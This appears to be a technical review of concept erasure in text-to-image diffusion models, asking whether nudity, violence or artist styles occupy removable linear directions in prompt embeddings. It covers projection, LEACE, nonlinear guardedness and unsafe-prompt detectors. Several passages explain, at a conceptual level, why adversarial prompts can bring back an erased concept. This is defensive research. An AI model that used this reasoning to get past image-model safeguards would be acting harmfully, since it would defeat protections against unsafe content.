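# Can unwanted concepts be isolated as directions in prompt embedding space?

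## How a prompt steers an image model, and what a concept direction would be

Text-to-image models are neural networks that generate a picture from a written description, the prompt. Developers train them on very large collections of captioned images from the web. Those collections include nudity, violence and the work of living artists, and the models can reproduce all three. Concept erasure is any change to a model or its inputs meant to stop it generating a chosen concept. Interest in it grew after August 2022, when Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for anyone to download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen prompts and pictures, but a user who has the weights can delete the screening code, so researchers began looking for ways to remove unwanted concepts from the model itself.

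An image model turns the prompt into a set of vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Many erasure methods assume that an unwanted concept corresponds to one direction, or a few directions, in the space of these vectors. If it does, a short algebraic operation can remove the concept and leave most other things unchanged. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on which vectors one means and on what the image network does with them.

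### From prompt to picture

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides Stable Diffusion into three parts. A text encoder turns a prompt, such as "a painting of a red boat", into vectors. Guided by those vectors, a denoiser turns random noise into a compressed image, step by step. An autoencoder then expands the compressed image into pixels.

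The tokenizer splits the prompt into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 49,408 entries and replaces each piece with its entry number. Common words have their own entries, so the six words in this prompt become six tokens. The tokenizer puts a start marker before them and an end marker after them, then pads the sequence to 77 positions with copies of the end marker. The end marker and its copies fill 70 of those positions.

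Each number picks out one row of the token embedding table, a vector of 768 values that doesn't depend on context, so both occurrences of "a" get the same row. The encoder adds a position vector to each one and passes the sequence through the 12 layers of CLIP's text network. OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with captions, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses its text encoder unchanged.

In each of those layers, a position draws only on itself and earlier positions. The output at "red" therefore carries some information about "a painting of a" but none about "boat". The output at the start marker is the same for every prompt. The end marker comes after all the words, so its output and those at the padding positions can carry information about the whole prompt. These seventy vectors are the end-of-text embeddings. All 77 output vectors together make up the prompt embedding, which is the only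 information about the prompt that the denoiser receives.

For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the denoising network Φ works on a compressed image, a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each. During training, developers add noise n to the compressed image and adjust Φ to predict that noise from the noisy version z_t and the prompt embedding c. The adjustments minimize the squared error ‖n − Φ(z_t, c)‖². To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise, uses Φ to predict the noise, and subtracts part of it, repeating the prediction and subtraction about 50 times.

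The prompt embedding enters the denoiser through 16 cross-attention layers. Write h_i for the image features at location i of the grid and c_j for the prompt embedding's vector at position j. Each layer has three learned matrices, which produce a query, a key and a value:

q_i = W_Q h_i,  k_j = W_K c_j,  v_j = W_V c_j

The layer compares the query at location i with all 77 keys and turns the scores into positive weights a_ij that sum to one (a softmax of q_i · k_j / √d, where d is the number of entries in a key). Location i then receives the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j a_ij v_j. The keys therefore determine which words a location attends to, while the values hold the information it receives from them. A location where the hull is forming would put much of its weight on "boat" and "red", and the value vectors from those positions would push its features toward a red hull.

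One more operation strengthens the prompt's hold on the picture. In classifier-free guidance the denoiser runs twice at every step, once with the prompt embedding and once with the embedding ∅ of an empty prompt. The software then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = Φ(z_t, ∅) + α (Φ(z_t, c) − Φ(z_t, ∅))

Stable Diffusion usually uses a guidance scale α of 7.5. If one number in the noise prediction is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.24 with it, the guided value is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50. The difference between the guided predictions for two prompt embeddings is 7.5 times the difference between their unguided predictions, because the empty-prompt terms cancel. If a faint effect of a concept survives an erasure method, guidance therefore amplifies it as much as the rest of the prompt.

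### Four places to look for a concept

Papers in this field use "text embedding" for several different objects, and a direction in one is generally not a direction in another.

| Place | Contents in Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Influence of the rest of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding table | 49,408 vectors of 768 numbers | None |
| Prompt embedding | 77 vectors of 768 numbers | All earlier positions |
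| Pooled embedding | One vector of 768 numbers, from the end marker | The whole prompt |
| Keys and values | 77 of each in all 16 cross-attention layers, with 320 to 1,280 numbers apiece | Same as the prompt embedding |

In *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) search the token embedding table for what is left of a concept after erasure. Other methods operate on the prompt embedding or rewrite the matrices that produce keys and values. The pooled embedding is the vector CLIP compares with pictures, so it is a convenient summary of a prompt, but the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4 never receives it. Some later models use pooled text features. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) place their removal method at the narrow layer through which text features enter the image network.

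The keys and values are computed from the prompt embedding by matrix multiplication alone, so an operation on the embedding can be equivalent to an edit to the weights. Suppose P is the matrix that picks out the part of a vector lying in some unwanted subspace. Removing that part from every c_j changes the value vectors to W_V(c_j − P c_j), which equals (W_V − W_V P) c_j. Replacing W_V with W_V − W_V P and treating W_K likewise in all 16 layers would therefore give the same pictures without changing the prompt embedding, provided the empty prompt also goes through the projection in both cases. The two methods differ in how easily a user can undo them, because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, anyone running a model locally can switch off a step that happens at inference time.

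No such equivalence holds between the token embedding table and the prompt embedding, because twelve nonlinear layers lie between them and mix information across words. Deleting whatever is particular to "boat" from every row of the table might not stop the encoder from producing much the same output from "a small wooden hull with a sail on the water".

### Directions, subspaces and projection

A direction is a vector of length one. The amount of a direction c in a vector p is the dot product p · c, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Multiplying c by this amount gives the component of p along c. In erasure papers, orthogonal projection means subtracting this component from p.

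For example, in three dimensions, let c = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and let p = (2, 1, 3). Then p · c = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the component of p along c is 2c = (1.2, 1.6, 0), and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6, 3). The dot product of the remainder with c is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the remainder has no component along c. The squared length of p is 14, the sum of 4 for the component and 10 for the remainder.

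A concept may need more than one direction. A subspace is everything one can build by adding multiples of a given set of directions, and its rank is the number of independent directions among them. With those directions as the columns of a matrix V, Chen and colleagues write the part of z that lies in the subspace as

Proj_V(z) = V (VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀ z

and erasure keeps z − Proj_V(z). The inverse in the middle corrects for directions that overlap. Suppose the unwanted subspace contains both c and e = (1, 0, 0). Taking c out of p and then e out of the result gives (0, −0.6, 3), whose dot product with c is −0.48: the second subtraction has put some of c back. The formula removes both at once and leaves (0, 0, 3).

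Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents each prompt as 77 vectors of 768 entries, so a rank-one projection removes only one of 768 dimensions at each position. The effect on another concept depends on the angle between its direction and the one removed. Suppose a harmless concept lies along e. Its dot product with c is 0.6, so projecting out c shortens it from 1 to 0.8 and turns it toward (0.64, −0.48, 0). If harmless and unwanted concepts share directions, no choice of rank removes the unwanted concept and leaves the harmless one fully intact. A higher rank removes more of the unwanted concept, but also more of the concepts near it.

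### Reading, adding and removing

The algebra does not guarantee that subtracting c removes a concept from the images. Papers often conflate three claims about a concept direction, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that the concept can be read from the direction, meaning that the dot product with c is high for prompts that involve the concept and low for others. To test this, researchers fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to labeled prompts. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the vectors, but it doesn't show whether the denoiser uses it. The probe may also be detecting a related concept. Prompts about boats tend to mention water, so a boat probe that detects water would score well on most test sets.

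Another claim is that adding the direction produces the concept. For example, adding a multiple of c to the embedding of "a painting of a meadow" makes a boat appear in the grass. This causal evidence is stronger than a probe's because it shows that the denoiser responds to the direction, but it establishes only one way to produce the concept.

Erasing a concept reliably by removing a direction requires that no prompt can produce the concept afterward. Suppose a denoiser draws a boat whenever either of two coordinates of its input, x or y, exceeds 1, and ordinary prompts about boats raise only x. A probe on x then finds every ordinary boat prompt, raising x in a meadow prompt adds a boat, and setting x to zero removes the boat from every ordinary prompt tested. The model therefore appears to need x to draw a boat, but an unusual string of words that raises y will still produce one. An adversarial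 prompt is an input of this kind, found by search, that makes a model produce a concept that had been erased from it.

A probe only has to work on a data set, and an addition experiment on a sample of prompts, but removal has to work for every input a user could supply. Even formal definitions of removal can leave out some of these inputs. Kim and Qi define success as the model's output not showing the concept when the prompt includes it. A model could meet this definition and still draw the concept for a prompt that never mentions it. Their survey covers such prompts separately, under robustness. Chen and colleagues recover a subspace linked to an erased concept, but state that it need not be unique or represent the concept completely. A concept would have to fill a subspace exactly, with nothing outside it, only under certain mathematical conditions.

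### How researchers measure erasure

To test whether a concept has been erased, researchers generate many pictures and run a classifier on them. For nudity, they usually use NudeNet, an open-source network that locates exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence score. For objects and artistic styles, they use image classifiers with the relevant categories. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the classifier detects the erased concept. Kim and Qi call the same fraction for ordinary prompts the "erasure success rate". The name is confusing because the rate counts pictures that still show the concept, so lower values are better.

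Test results depend on the prompts as much as on the classifier. The standard set for unsafe content is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which holds 4,703 prompts that real users wrote. It spans several kinds of inappropriate content, so a nudity rate over the full set will be much lower than one over its sexual prompts, and the two figures are not comparable. Tests of object removal use templates such as "a photo of" followed by the object, and tests of style removal use prompts that name an artist. Other collections, including those of the attack papers MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, consist of adversarial prompts. A low rate on I2P is weak evidence of a low rate on adversarial prompts. An attack success rate also depends on how long the attacker searched and how many pictures each prompt was allowed.

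Classifiers err in both directions, and the errors distort low rates most proportionally. If the true rate is r, and the classifier misses a fraction m of real cases and raises false alarms on a fraction f of clean pictures, the measured rate is r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f. Suppose, for illustration, that m = 10% and f = 3%. A true rate of 50% is then measured as 46.5%, but a true rate of 2% is measured as 4.7%, and more than half of those detections are false. Differences of a few points between two strong erasure methods may therefore reflect the classifier or the confidence threshold its users chose. Styles are also difficult to classify because people disagree about what counts as an imitation of a painter.

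A model that produces only gray squares would pass every test of this kind, so researchers also measure what the erasure has cost. They usually do this with captions from COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between CLIP's vector for the picture and its vector for the prompt, and higher is better. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. A standard image network turns every picture into a feature vector, and the formula compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the two sets:

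FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID is better, but FID ignores the prompts, so a model that draws a convincing horse when asked for a boat can still score well. Both measures are also averages over broad sets of prompts, so they can hide narrow damage. Kim and Qi give the example of erasing Van Gogh in a way that also changes how the model renders other painters. Tests on everyday photographs would barely detect that change.

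### The text encoders of current models

Most of the evidence on concept directions comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its close relatives, which are now very old. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranks 165 entries by human preference, and 1.4's successor, Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in October 2022, is last with a rating of 455. The best models there with downloadable weights are Qwen-Image-2.1, at 1035, followed by Ideogram 4.0 and FLUX.2 [dev]. Black Forest Labs released a newer one, FLUX 3 Image Klein, in October 2026 and ranks it ahead of Qwen-Image-2.1 in its own evaluations.

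These models have largely replaced CLIP's text network with general language models, many of which also accept images. FLUX 3 Image Klein gets its text vectors from Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, according to NVIDIA (2026), and the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes using a frozen Qwen3-VL the same way. Ideogram 4.0 uses the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, and i-scoop reports that it draws on 13 of the encoder's intermediate layers, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses one output. FLUX.2 uses Mistral Small, according to a University of Virginia course guide. Developers have not settled which encoder is best. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B did best of four candidates, all from the Qwen family. But in the tests reported in *i1* (2026), Qwen3-VL encoders smaller than that one did worse than Google's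 T5Gemma.

The way the image network takes in the text has also changed, and this may matter more for projection than the change in encoder. Kumar and colleagues contrast the older U-Net models, which keep the text vectors fixed throughout generation, with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, which process text and image together and update the text vectors at every layer. FLUX 3 Image Klein, Qwen-Image-2.0 and Ideogram 4.0 all use some version of this joint design. In these models, projecting a subspace out of the prompt embedding removes it only from the input to the first layer. Later layers write new content into the text vectors, some of it from the image, and the projection does not keep that content out of the subspace. After the first layer, projecting the embedding is also no longer exactly equivalent to editing the key and value matrices. Kumar and colleagues observe that most evaluations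 of erasure by retraining still use U-Net models.

Some recent image models are not diffusion models. *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Nvidia released one that builds a picture token by token, as a language model builds a sentence. Infinity, an earlier model that also predicts its pictures piece by piece, computes its text vectors once and uses them through cross-attention at every layer. In this respect, it is closer to Stable Diffusion 1.4 than to FLUX.

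## When a concept can form a linear subspace

Two papers from 2023 give the clearest conditions under which linear algebra can isolate a concept. One shows when a concept occupies a subspace of the denoiser's output. The other shows what a linear operation can remove from any set of vectors, including prompt embeddings. Neither shows that a few fixed directions in the prompt embedding contain all the information the denoiser uses to draw a concept, which many erasure methods require.

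### Concepts in the denoiser's output

In *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023) assume that a person looks at an image, notices certain things about it and writes a caption. They let a hidden variable C stand for everything in the image that matters to the caption, and they define a concept as any variable that C determines. The presence of a mathematician in the picture is therefore a concept, unlike the redness of its fourteenth pixel. A prompt specifies a probability distribution over concepts. For example, "a nurse" fixes the profession and makes a hospital likely, while "a person" leaves the sex open.

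A representation, in their sense, is any function of the prompt that is enough to determine the distribution of images. Let Z be the concept one wants to control and W the other concepts in the prompt. A representation is arithmetically composable if, whenever the distributions Q_Z and Q_W are independent, it splits into a sum:

Rep(Q_Z × Q_W) = Rep_Z(Q_Z) + Rep_W(Q_W)

Each term has to stay in its own fixed subspace. Changing a picture's style from Baroque to Pop art would then change only the style term, whatever the picture shows.

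The result concerns one particular representation, the score. For a noisy image y and a prompt x, the score is

s[x](y) = ∇_y log p(y | x)

The score is the direction in which a small change to the noisy image y would most increase y's probability given the prompt. The denoiser's noise prediction equals the score up to a factor that depends only on the denoising step. The score representation of a prompt is therefore the denoiser's output as a function of y, and the same prompt gives different vectors for different values of y.

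The score is composable if the image is causally separable, which means that it consists of a part that depends only on Z, a part that depends only on W, and a remainder that depends on neither. Given the values of Z and W, the parts must vary independently, and a smooth, invertible function must assemble them into the image. The proof is short. Independence makes the probability of the image a product of factors, the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

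s(y) = s_Z(y) + s_W(y) + s₀(y)

The last term is the same for every prompt, so subtracting the score of a baseline prompt removes it and leaves the sum that composability requires.

An image of two pixels shows how this works. Suppose the first pixel is z plus random noise of variance one, and the second is w plus noise of the same kind. The score is then (z − y₁, w − y₂). Changing z from −1 to 1 adds (2, 0) to it whatever w is, so the subspace of Z is the first axis. The example also shows why Wang and colleagues replace a concept's component when they edit a picture, instead of deleting it. Setting the first entry to zero would remove the −y₁ as well as the z, and the denoiser needs that term to clean up the pixel. With P for the projection onto the subspace of Z, their edit is

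s_edit = (I − P) s[original prompt] + P s[new prompt]

The prompt "a portrait of a mathematician" nearly always produced men. Taking the second term from the prompt "person", to neutralize sex, produced a mixture of men and women.

None of this applies to the text encoder's output. The prompt embedding counts as a representation because it also determines the distribution of images, but the proof doesn't show that it is additive. The proof depends on the logarithm of a probability, and CLIP's vectors are not logarithms of anything comparable. Scores and embeddings also belong to different spaces. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the score at one noisy image has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 entries. P changes with the image, so the procedure has to run the denoiser on extra prompts and recompute P at every step. A projection of the prompt embedding applies one fixed matrix to vectors of 768 entries. The denoiser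 responds nonlinearly to those vectors, so a linear subspace of scores need not come from a linear subspace of embeddings.

The proposition has other demanding assumptions. Separability must hold at every noise level, but an image that splits into independent parts may no longer do so once noise is added. Wang and colleagues also assume that the model has learned the true distribution of images for each caption. The odd strings of words that attackers find hardly ever occur as captions, so the theory is a poor guide to what a model does with them.

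### How many directions a concept needs

If Z has L possible values, its subspace at any one noisy image has at most L − 1 dimensions. The score for a mixture of values is a weighted average of the scores for the pure values, with weights that add up to one, so every difference between scores is a combination of L − 1 basic differences. A concept with two values therefore needs one direction. If a concept combines K smaller ones, each affecting its own part of the image, and the k-th has L_k values, the bound is the sum of L_k − 1 over all K. For example, if a style were a choice among five palettes, four kinds of brushstroke and six textures, there would be 120 styles, but the bound would be 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 dimensions instead of 119.

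Wang and colleagues caution that these bounds rely on the special structure of the score and may fail for other representations. The bounds also apply to only one noisy image at a time, so they do not limit how many directions a single fixed projection would need for all images. Researchers have to measure how many dimensions a concept occupies in a real text encoder, or after erasure.

Wang and colleagues estimated a subspace by writing prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a man" and "a woman", and taking the differences between the prompts' scores. For style, they used a list of 28 style names and kept the directions that explained most of the variation.

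They then tested the method on Stable Diffusion with seven styles and seven subjects that rarely go together, such as a nuclear power plant in Baroque painting. For each of the 49 pairs, ten raters ranked three images by how well they showed the style while keeping the subject. Raters preferred concept algebra in 47.6% of cases, compared with 16.4% for concept composition, which adds the style's score without any projection, and 16.2% for direct prompting. In the remaining 19.8%, raters judged all the images bad.

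The lead is large but has more than one possible explanation. For styles, the procedure used only the original prompt for the first fifth of the denoising steps, which helps preserve the subject. Wang and colleagues describe no such start for the other methods. The standard errors, about 0.02, are also what 490 independent judgments would give, but ten people judged the same 49 sets of images, so their judgments may not be independent. The experiment tested adding a style rather than removing one.

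A comparison with negative prompting, which subtracts the score of an unwanted description from the score of the prompt, comes closer to testing removal. For the prompt "a portrait of a king", negative prompting with "male" left the figures male, while concept algebra with "female" changed them. This is only one prompt with a handful of images, but it agrees with the theory, since subtracting a whole score also disturbs everything else the unwanted description implies.

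### Deer, humans and directions that do not transfer

Wang and colleagues also give a case where separability fails. Let W be species, with the values deer and human, and let Z be sex. Male deer have antlers and men do not, so no part of the image shows sex independently of species. A sex direction computed from deer should therefore not work on people. To test this, they computed a direction from "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass", but it failed to turn a portrait of a nurse into a portrait of a man. A direction computed from "a man" and "a woman" did change the apparent sex in a nurse's portrait.

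When separability fails, a concept may still form a linear subspace, but it may need a direction for each context in which it looks different. Suppose one pixel shows antlers and another shows a beard. Changing the sex of a deer moves the score along the first axis, and changing the sex of a human moves it along the second. Neither axis represents sex in both species, but the plane containing them does. Removing the plane also removes more of the harmless concepts that overlap with it, and it requires knowing all the contexts. Someone who has sampled only deer will leave the human direction in place.

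*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding the scores of separate models works under a similar condition, when each concept differs from a common background in its own set of coordinates. In experiments with colored objects on a gray background, yellow objects combined successfully with blue, cyan and magenta ones, but not with brown, gray, green or red ones. Yellow differs from the gray background mainly in the blue channel, and the colors that combined with it are the ones whose blue channel is similar to the background's. The proof partly extends to concepts that separate only after a nonlinear change of coordinates, but the combined image may then be hard to produce with the standard denoising procedure.

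In networks that process images, a concept's direction often fails to transfer from one kind of image to another. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested 46 of these networks, including CLIP's image encoders, to see whether a change such as "two to three" has the same direction in handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. They found a consistent direction for this change within one kind of image in every case, but across kinds the direction did better than chance in only 46.9% of cases. In one CLIP image encoder, the direction from finger pictures had an average cosine of 0.74 with the same change in other finger pictures, but only 0.23 with the change in handwritten digits. Transfer also varied by concept. The change from dry to wet had a consistent direction within one kind of image in 97.8% of cases but transferred across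 kinds in 18.3%, whereas the change from ancient to modern transferred in 81.7%.

Sonthalia and colleagues call this pattern fragmented linearity. A probe trained on all the images together could still separate twos from threes, because it can separate two groups even when the changes between them point in different directions. The pattern is weaker in better networks. Those with more consistent directions within one kind of image also tended to have directions that transferred to other kinds. Text may fragment less than images because, as Sonthalia and colleagues point out, the phrases "3 fingers" and "the digit 3" share an explicit symbol, which the corresponding pictures lack.

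Concepts that come in degrees can also be hard to capture with a single direction. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) prompted FLUX.1 models for ordered series such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. The activations for the middle terms lay well off the straight line between the ends. Following a fitted curve instead of the line brought the images closer to those that direct prompts produce, and lowered FID from 47.9 to 28.6 in the one-step version of the model. An eraser that takes its direction from extreme examples could therefore miss intermediate ones. A subspace of higher rank reduces this problem, because a curve can lie entirely within a plane, and projecting out that plane removes the whole curve.

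### What a linear eraser guarantees

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) studies vectors that a network has already computed, each labeled by whether the concept is present, and the smallest edit that hides this label from every linear predictor. A linear predictor multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a constant. The vectors have linear guardedness if, for every convex loss function, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Convex loss functions include the usual ones for training classifiers.

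Belrose and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to two simpler conditions. One is that the vectors have the same mean in every class. The other is that every entry of the vector has zero covariance with the label. The argument from equal means goes as follows. For a convex loss, replacing each vector with the mean of its class can only lower a linear predictor's expected loss. If the class means are all equal, the predictor then receives the same vector every time, so it can do no better than a constant. The link to covariance is an identity, in which X_i is an entry of the vector and Z_j equals 1 for members of class j and 0 for the rest:

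Cov(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z = j) · (E[X_i | Z = j] − E[X_i])

The left side is zero for every entry and class exactly when the class means agree. Shifting each class to a common mean, which is a form of steering, would also meet the condition, but it requires the label of every new vector. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) needs labels only to fit its formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened data covaries with the concept. The formula centers and whitens the vector, finds the part that covaries with the concept, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. Of all linear erasers with an added constant that achieve guardedness, this one changes the vectors least in mean square. Erasing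 a concept with two values removes at most one dimension.

An orthogonal projection usually changes a vector more than is necessary to erase a concept. Suppose a vector has two entries, x₁ and x₂ = x₁ + Z, where x₁ is 1 or −1 at random and Z is an independent concept that is also 1 or −1 at random. Only x₂ covaries with Z, so an orthogonal projection sets x₂ to zero, and the mean squared change is 2. LEACE sets x₂ equal to x₁ instead. This also removes Z, but the mean squared change is only 1 because LEACE keeps the part of x₂ that comes from x₁.

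In tests on language models, the edits were small. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies. Linear classifiers then predicted gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech categories. An older method, which repeatedly trains a classifier and projects out its direction, removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information.

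The part-of-speech experiment also suggests that a layer where a concept is easy to read may be a poor place to remove it, because the network may rely on the concept more at another layer. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how much worse the model became at predicting missing words. Erasing it at layer 11 did the most damage, but linear probes read parts of speech best at earlier layers.

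Guardedness also applies only to a particular set of vectors. LEACE estimates means and covariances from a sample, so its guarantee covers that sample and does not automatically extend to unseen data, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. For an image model, the sample would be the embeddings of ordinary prompts with and without the concept. The eraser holds one or a few coordinates constant for every possible prompt, but the other coordinates are uncorrelated with the concept only for prompts like those in the sample.

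### Four points that a linear eraser leaves alone

Linear guardedness can leave a concept fully intact, even on the sample used to fit the eraser. Suppose there are four equally likely points, (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the concept is present when the signs agree. The points with the concept and the points without it both have mean (0, 0), so the covariance with the label is zero. The points are therefore already linearly guarded, and the eraser returns them unchanged because P is zero in the LEACE formula. But the product x₁x₂ is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, so a model that can multiply the coordinates recovers the concept perfectly. The absolute value of x₁ + x₂ also separates the two cases, and a small neural network can compute it with two simple units.

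A linear rule can still predict a linearly guarded concept better than a constant answer does. Calling the concept present when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1 is correct for three of the four points, while a constant answer is correct for two. The definition allows this because it covers only convex losses, and the error rate is not a convex loss.

Adding a third entry x₃, which is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, extends the example to a concept that is easy to read. A linear probe now scores 100%, and LEACE removes x₃ completely. This leaves the original four points, from which a nonlinear reader still recovers the concept without error. A perfect linear probe shows that the class means differ, but not what information will remain once they are equal. We therefore can't infer that a linear projection will remove a linearly readable concept without some further premise about the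 reader.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives an example of the same shape, with one cluster of points in each quadrant of the plane. It shows that an ordinary four-way classifier can recover the concept from guarded vectors. The classifier's raw scores are linear in the vector and contain no linear information about the concept, but the softmax that turns them into probabilities is nonlinear and can identify the quadrant.

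Cross-attention also contains a softmax. Suppose one position of the prompt embedding has an attention score of x₁ and a value of x₂, and the only other position has a score and a value of zero. An image location then receives x₂ · e^x₁ / (e^x₁ + 1). This is 0.73 or −0.27 at the two points where the concept is present, and −0.73 or 0.27 at the two where it is absent. The layer therefore moves the class means from zero to 0.23 and −0.23, which is enough to make the concept linearly readable again. If the eraser operates on token embeddings, they also pass through the text encoder's nonlinear layers before reaching cross-attention.

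The example does not show that real networks store concepts this way, but studies of language models suggest that they often do in part. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) used several nonlinear classifiers to try to recover erased concepts from vectors. In the main tests, the classifiers still recovered gender or race at 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best of the earlier erasure methods, some of which were nonlinear.

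A projection can remove such traces, but it may have to remove most of the space. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) used the biographies and BERT vectors with 768 entries, the same number as in Stable Diffusion 1.4's prompt embedding. A nonlinear classifier originally identified gender with 99.4% accuracy. Removing 618 of the 768 dimensions lowered this to 55.9%, close to the chance level of 53.5%, but also lowered accuracy at predicting the profession from 80.0% to 65.5%. LEACE had removed one dimension and lowered profession accuracy by two points, but it protects only against linear classifiers.

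It is an open question how much other information must be lost to hide a concept from nonlinear classifiers. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide it from all of them without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves a more hopeful result for an idealized case, in which the concept is statistically independent of all the other content. A network can then remove the concept and lose nothing else if it reconstructs the original vector from the erased vector and the concept label, while keeping the erased vector independent of the label. If the concept and the other content are statistically dependent, some of the content one wants to keep reveals the concept, so no method can remove the concept completely and preserve everything else.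 Akbari and colleagues found that the strength of this dependence varies between models. With vectors from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter language model, and with profession labels to guide the erasure, they removed gender completely with only a mild loss of accuracy.

These guardedness experiments fix the vectors and train the best possible classifier to detect the concept. In an image model, the denoiser's weights are fixed and the user changes the vectors by choosing the prompt. Erasure therefore doesn't require guardedness, because the denoiser may not respond to a trace of the concept that a trained classifier could detect. Guardedness also doesn't ensure erasure, even if it holds against nonlinear classifiers, because the user can write prompts outside the set that the guarantee covers.

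### Nudity and the separability assumption

Wang and colleagues tested sex, artistic style, facial expression and animals, but not nudity, so the case against separability for nudity rests on reasoning rather than measurement. Separability would require one part of the image to depend on whether the person is clothed, and to vary independently of the part that depends on the rest of the prompt. But the visible difference between a clothed and an unclothed figure depends on the person's body and on the pose, which determines how much of the body faces the viewer. It also depends on the setting, because people wear different clothes in an office than on a beach. Whether an image counts as nudity can also depend on the person, since many people consider a bare chest nudity on a woman but not on a man.

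If this is right, neither the proposition about scores nor the bound of one direction for a concept with two values applies to nudity. A standing figure in a photograph, a reclining figure in an oil painting and a marble statue could each contribute its own direction, as antlers and beards do for sex. Removing a subspace estimated from one of them would then erase only part of the concept. In practice, however, separability is a matter of degree. When Simai and colleagues made the concept and the remaining content slightly dependent in a simulation, erasure became only slightly worse, so a moderate failure of separability might not weaken erasure much.

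The argument is also weaker for text than for images. A caption can use the same word for a nude in a photograph and a nude in marble, and a text encoder could represent that word by nearly the same direction in both cases, leaving its appearance to the denoiser. The prompt embedding could therefore have a shared direction even if the concept is not separable in images, but no theorem would guarantee it. Removing the word's direction might also do little about prompts that imply nudity through a pose or setting without naming it. Researchers could test whether the direction is shared as Sonthalia and colleagues tested counting, by computing the direction from clothed to unclothed separately for several kinds of figure and several phrasings of the prompt, then checking how well each direction works on the others.

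## Where text encoders hold unwanted content

A linear rule applied to CLIP's internal vectors can pick out sexual, violent and hateful prompts almost without error. Removing the content is harder because the text encoder copies it to many positions in the prompt embedding, most of which don't correspond to any word in the prompt.

### Reading unsafe prompts from attention heads

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AEIOU*, gathered over 35,000 prompts: harmless captions from COCO, openly unsafe human-written prompts, and adversarial prompts from five attack methods. They first plotted the pooled embeddings with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions along which the vectors vary most. Safe and unsafe prompts overlapped considerably. A linear rule might still separate them, because the method ignores the labels and the plot could leave out a direction along which the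 two classes differ. The paper's main comparison doesn't include such a rule applied to pooled embeddings.

Safe and unsafe prompts were easier to tell apart in the encoder's individual attention heads, some of which placed them in distinct groups. Each of the 12 layers has 12 heads, which gather information from earlier positions in parallel before the layer adds their outputs together. One head separated violent and hateful prompts from harmless ones, but not sexual prompts, while another separated sexual and hateful prompts but not violent ones. Wang and colleagues argue that adding the heads' outputs together blends these signals with everything else in the prompt.

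Their detector, AEIOU, computes one direction for each head from its output at the end marker:

u = S⁻¹ (μ_unsafe − μ_safe)

Here μ_unsafe and μ_safe are the mean outputs for the two classes, and S measures how much prompts vary around the mean of their own class. Suppose the means differ by 1 in each of two uncorrelated entries, but the first entry has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 100. Then u is (1, 0.01), so the detector relies almost entirely on the first entry, where the difference is larger relative to the variance. A prompt's score is its component along u, averaged over all 144 heads, and the detector flags any prompt whose score exceeds a threshold.

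Wang and colleagues fitted the directions on 2,000 prompts and tested them on the rest. GuardT2I and Latent Guard, two of the detectors they compared with their own, also use the text encoder, but only its output.

| Detector | Unsafe prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AEIOU on Stable Diffusion 1.4's CLIP encoder | 98.3% | 0.9% |
| AEIOU on a larger CLIP encoder | 97.5% | 0.8% |
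| AEIOU on T5 | 97.3% | 1.0% |
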